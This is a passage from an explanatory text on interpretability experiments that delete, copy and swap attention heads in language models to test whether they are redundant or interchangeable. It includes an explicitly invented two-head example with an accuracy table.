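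Two-way swaps can also reveal similarities. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how models remember which objects are in which boxes. Some prompts describe a box's contents, while others describe putting objects into it. In one group of heads, the two kinds of prompt used mostly different heads, working at different tokens, but swaps between the prompts worked better for this group than for any other.

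Varying the signal's strength makes a failure more informative. In one test, Quirke tried to make Qwen subtract instead of add (or the reverse) in problems such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*, by adding a signal that distinguishes the two operations. The test counted only if some strength clearly changed the model's output without spoiling its answers when the signal matched the prompt's operation. None of 32 attempts in either direction produced the other operation's answer, so the true success rate is probably below 11%. The result is less convincing for one direction, where the signal had hardly any effect at any strength.

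To look for backups, Quirke listed the five most important heads for each task and tested all 31 combinations of them. This can show that two heads on the list compensate for each other. But Quirke chose the heads by how much damage removing each one alone caused, so a backup that becomes active only after another head fails might not be on the list. Quirke also switched off random groups of 8 or 32 heads, which could detect some of these backups.

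An average over many inputs can hide failures. For the two most similar layers that Garcia found in GPT-2 Medium, the divergence after copying averaged 0.036 but reached 0.25 on the worst of 100 prompts. Rankings of layer pairs based on 20 and on 100 prompts were very similar, so a small sample may be enough to find promising pairs but still miss the inputs on which they fail.

### A constructed example with two heads

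The numbers in this example are invented. A language model chooses between two names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Head B is in a later layer than head A. To delete a head, the experimenter replaces its output with its average over many prompts. To swap heads, the experimenter copies the weights of one into the other's slot.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Conclusion so far |
|---|---|---|
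| Intact model | 96% | The model can do the task |
| A deleted | 95% | A seems unimportant |
| B deleted | 94% | B seems unimportant too |
| Both deleted | 55% | The model needs at least one of them |
| A copied back into its own slot, B deleted | 94% | Copying does no harm |
| Untrained head in A's slot, B deleted | 56% | A's slot needs a suitable head |
| B in A's slot, B's own slot empty | 91% | B can replace A |
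| A in B's slot, A's own slot empty | 63% | A cannot replace B at its normal strength |

The double deletion shows that A and B can each make up for the loss of the other, but not that they do the same thing. For example, A might use the order of the names while B uses the number of times each name appears, and either clue would be enough to find the answer.

B's own slot has to be empty when B's copy goes into A's slot. If B also stayed in place, accuracy might be 95%, but this wouldn't be evidence of shared function, because accuracy is also 95% with A deleted. The intact model scores only one point more, so a donor would have almost nothing to restore. With B deleted, accuracy is 55% when A's slot is empty and 94% when it holds A's own weights, a gap of 39 points. B's copy recovers 36 of these points, or 92%, and the untrained head recovers one.

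The last row shows that A and B are not interchangeable, though they would have seemed so without it. Suppose copying B's own weights back into B's slot, with A deleted, gives 95%. A then recovers only 8 of 40 points in that slot, or 20%.

The swap might have failed because A's output is too small for B's layer, which is later and has longer vectors. Suppose doubling A's output raises accuracy to 90%, while doubling the untrained head's output makes no difference. A then seems to carry suitable information, but at the wrong strength for B's slot. The two heads are still not interchangeable without rescaling, but they are more alike than the failed swap suggested.

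The example so far uses one type of prompt and one score. Suppose that on new sentence templates, accuracy with B in A's slot fell from 91% to 60%, while accuracy with A's own weights stayed at 93%. We could then say only that B replaces A on the original type of sentence. If the model with B in A's slot still chose the right names but became worse at predicting ordinary text, B would be replacing only part of what A does.

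### Reading the pattern of results

The evidence supports interchangeability if each part works almost as well in the other's slot as the original part does, while leaving the slot empty or filling it with a random part works much worse. This should hold with known backups removed, at normal signal sizes, on new inputs and for every behaviour the claim covers.

Redundancy is likely if deleting either part does little harm but deleting both does a lot. A random part working as well as the real donor also suggests redundancy, especially if both fail once the experimenter removes a third part. Only the swaps can show whether redundant parts are interchangeable.

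A bypass is more likely if the behaviour returns while the slot is still empty, as in the yeast that grew without *CDC25* after losing *IRA1*. Training a host network after a swap might also create a bypass, so researchers should give the same training to a host with a random part. If that host recovers just as well, the training has probably created a way around the missing part. A donor that works only at many times the normal signal size may also be using a route the host does not normally use.

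A swap that works in only one direction is ambiguous, because the donor may contain more information than the host needs, or the other slot may need a signal of a different size. A failed swap is uninformative if the host's own part also fails after the same procedure. Even if that control succeeds, the method may be unable to detect the kind of signal being tested. Quirke checked for this by inserting a known task signal into Qwen. The signal raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but it never overrode a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite. The prompts in the failed head transfers also explicitly asked for the opposite.
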